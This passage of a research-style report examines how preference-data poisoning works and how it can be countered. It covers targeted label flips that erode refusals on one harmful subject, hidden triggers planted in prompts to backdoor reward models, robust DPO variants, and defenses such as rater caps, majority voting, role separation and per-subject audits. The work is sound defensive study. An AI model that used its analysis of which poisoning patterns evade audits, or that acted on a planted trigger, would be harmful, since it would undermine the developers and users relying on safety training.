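| 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
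| 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

With 5 or 10% of labels flipped, the penalty moved the model further from clean DPO than the flips did. Adding trimming to the penalty made almost no difference at any flip rate. Trimming did slightly better on the other two datasets at 20 and 30%, but not at 5%.

The developer also has to guess K. With 20% of the labels flipped, versions with the penalty beat plain DPO for every assumed K from 0 to 32% of the data, even though the guarantee fails if K is too low. Versions without the penalty mostly got worse as K rose. The researchers could pick the best K by comparing each model with one trained on clean labels, but a real developer doesn't have that model.

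### Beyond log-linear models

In a neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by

β [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ],

and this changes as the weights θ change. A pair with a low score at the start can have a high one later, so a single ranking made before training no longer limits what a flip can do. The argument from curvature fails as well, because a network's loss doesn't bend upwards everywhere.

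Yang and colleagues ran a first test on a very small network with 272 trainable weights and fixed text features as input. With 30% of labels flipped, the distance from clean DPO was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Trim-K without the penalty again did worse than plain DPO, at 0.297. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the distance for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. They did not test a language model or measure whether a model gives harmful answers.

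On safety data, Trim-K might also remove the pairs that teach refusal most clearly and keep the ones that teach it least. A refusal and a page of spyware instructions have little in common, so their features may be far apart, while those of two vague harmful answers are probably much closer together. Trim-K would do little for the 2,000-pair subject unless its flipped pairs had unusually high scores. If their scores were typical, removing the top 1,000 of 100,000 pairs would take out only about 10 of the 1,000 flips.

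### Limits on any one rater

Developers can also limit how many labels a dishonest person controls. None of these studies tests such limits against targeted flips, so the argument for them is based on arithmetic.

The simplest defense is to cap the number of labels per rater. At three minutes per pair, one person could label 212 pairs in under 11 hours. If 40 raters share 100,000 pairs equally, as a team the size of InstructGPT's might, each controls 2.5% of the labels. With 6,400 raters, the share is below 0.02%. A cap on the total isn't enough, though, because a rater allowed 1,000 labels could use them all on one subject. If the developer also limits each rater to 20 of that subject's 2,000 pairs, flipping half of the 2,000 takes 50 people working together. Assigning pairs at random makes it even harder for raters to concentrate on one subject.

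Capping how many pairs each rater can label requires more raters, and each rater then labels too few pairs for gold items to measure accuracy well. Caps also fail if one person can open many accounts.

Labelling each pair three times gives limited protection against deliberate flips, because when one rater gives the wrong label on purpose, a mistake by either of the other two makes the majority wrong. If honest raters err 5% of the time, this happens on about 10% of the pairs the dishonest rater flips. If they err 20% of the time, which is closer to the published agreement figures, the majority is wrong on 36% of those pairs, compared with 10.4% when all three raters are honest.

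Having different people write the prompts and judge the responses would mainly protect against hidden triggers. Rando and Tramèr suggest this in a footnote and note that Anthropic had one person do both. Suppose 5% of the people in each role are dishonest and the developer pairs them at random. Dishonest writers could still put a trigger into their prompts, but honest judges would label 95% of those prompts. Ignoring honest mistakes, the flip rate among prompts with the trigger would fall from 100% to about 5%, and the model would learn from the honest labels to ignore the trigger. Separating the roles does nothing against a judge who flips labels on a subject without using a trigger. It is also impossible when chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, unless someone else relabels those pairs.

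Auditing each subject separately can catch flips concentrated in one subject. Suppose the 100,000 pairs are divided equally among 50 subjects, and ordinary errors affect 10% of labels. An expert checks 20 pairs from each subject, or 1,000 in total, and the developer investigates any subject with six or more errors. A subject with half its labels flipped would be missed only 2% of the time, and about one ordinary subject in 90 would be flagged by mistake. If the same 1,000 checks were drawn at random from the whole dataset, they would show an error rate of about 11% instead of 10%, a difference of only one standard error.

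This works only if the developer defines subjects narrowly enough. If the 2,000 pairs sit inside a broader category of 20,000, the category's error rate rises only from 10% to 14%, and 20 checks will rarely reveal the increase. Checking each rater's accuracy by subject also helps. A rater who is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but wrong on every pair in a subject that makes up 5% of their work still has an overall accuracy of 85.5%, which few developers would question.

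Category audits can miss a hidden trigger because the prompts that contain it may be spread over many subjects. A list of suspicious strings would be a weak check, since Rando and Tramèr tried seven different triggers and all of them worked on the reward model. Having different people write the prompts and judge the responses looks more promising. Researchers could test this without hiring anyone by repeating the 2023 experiment with honest labels on 95% of the prompts that contain the trigger, then measuring whether the trigger still works.
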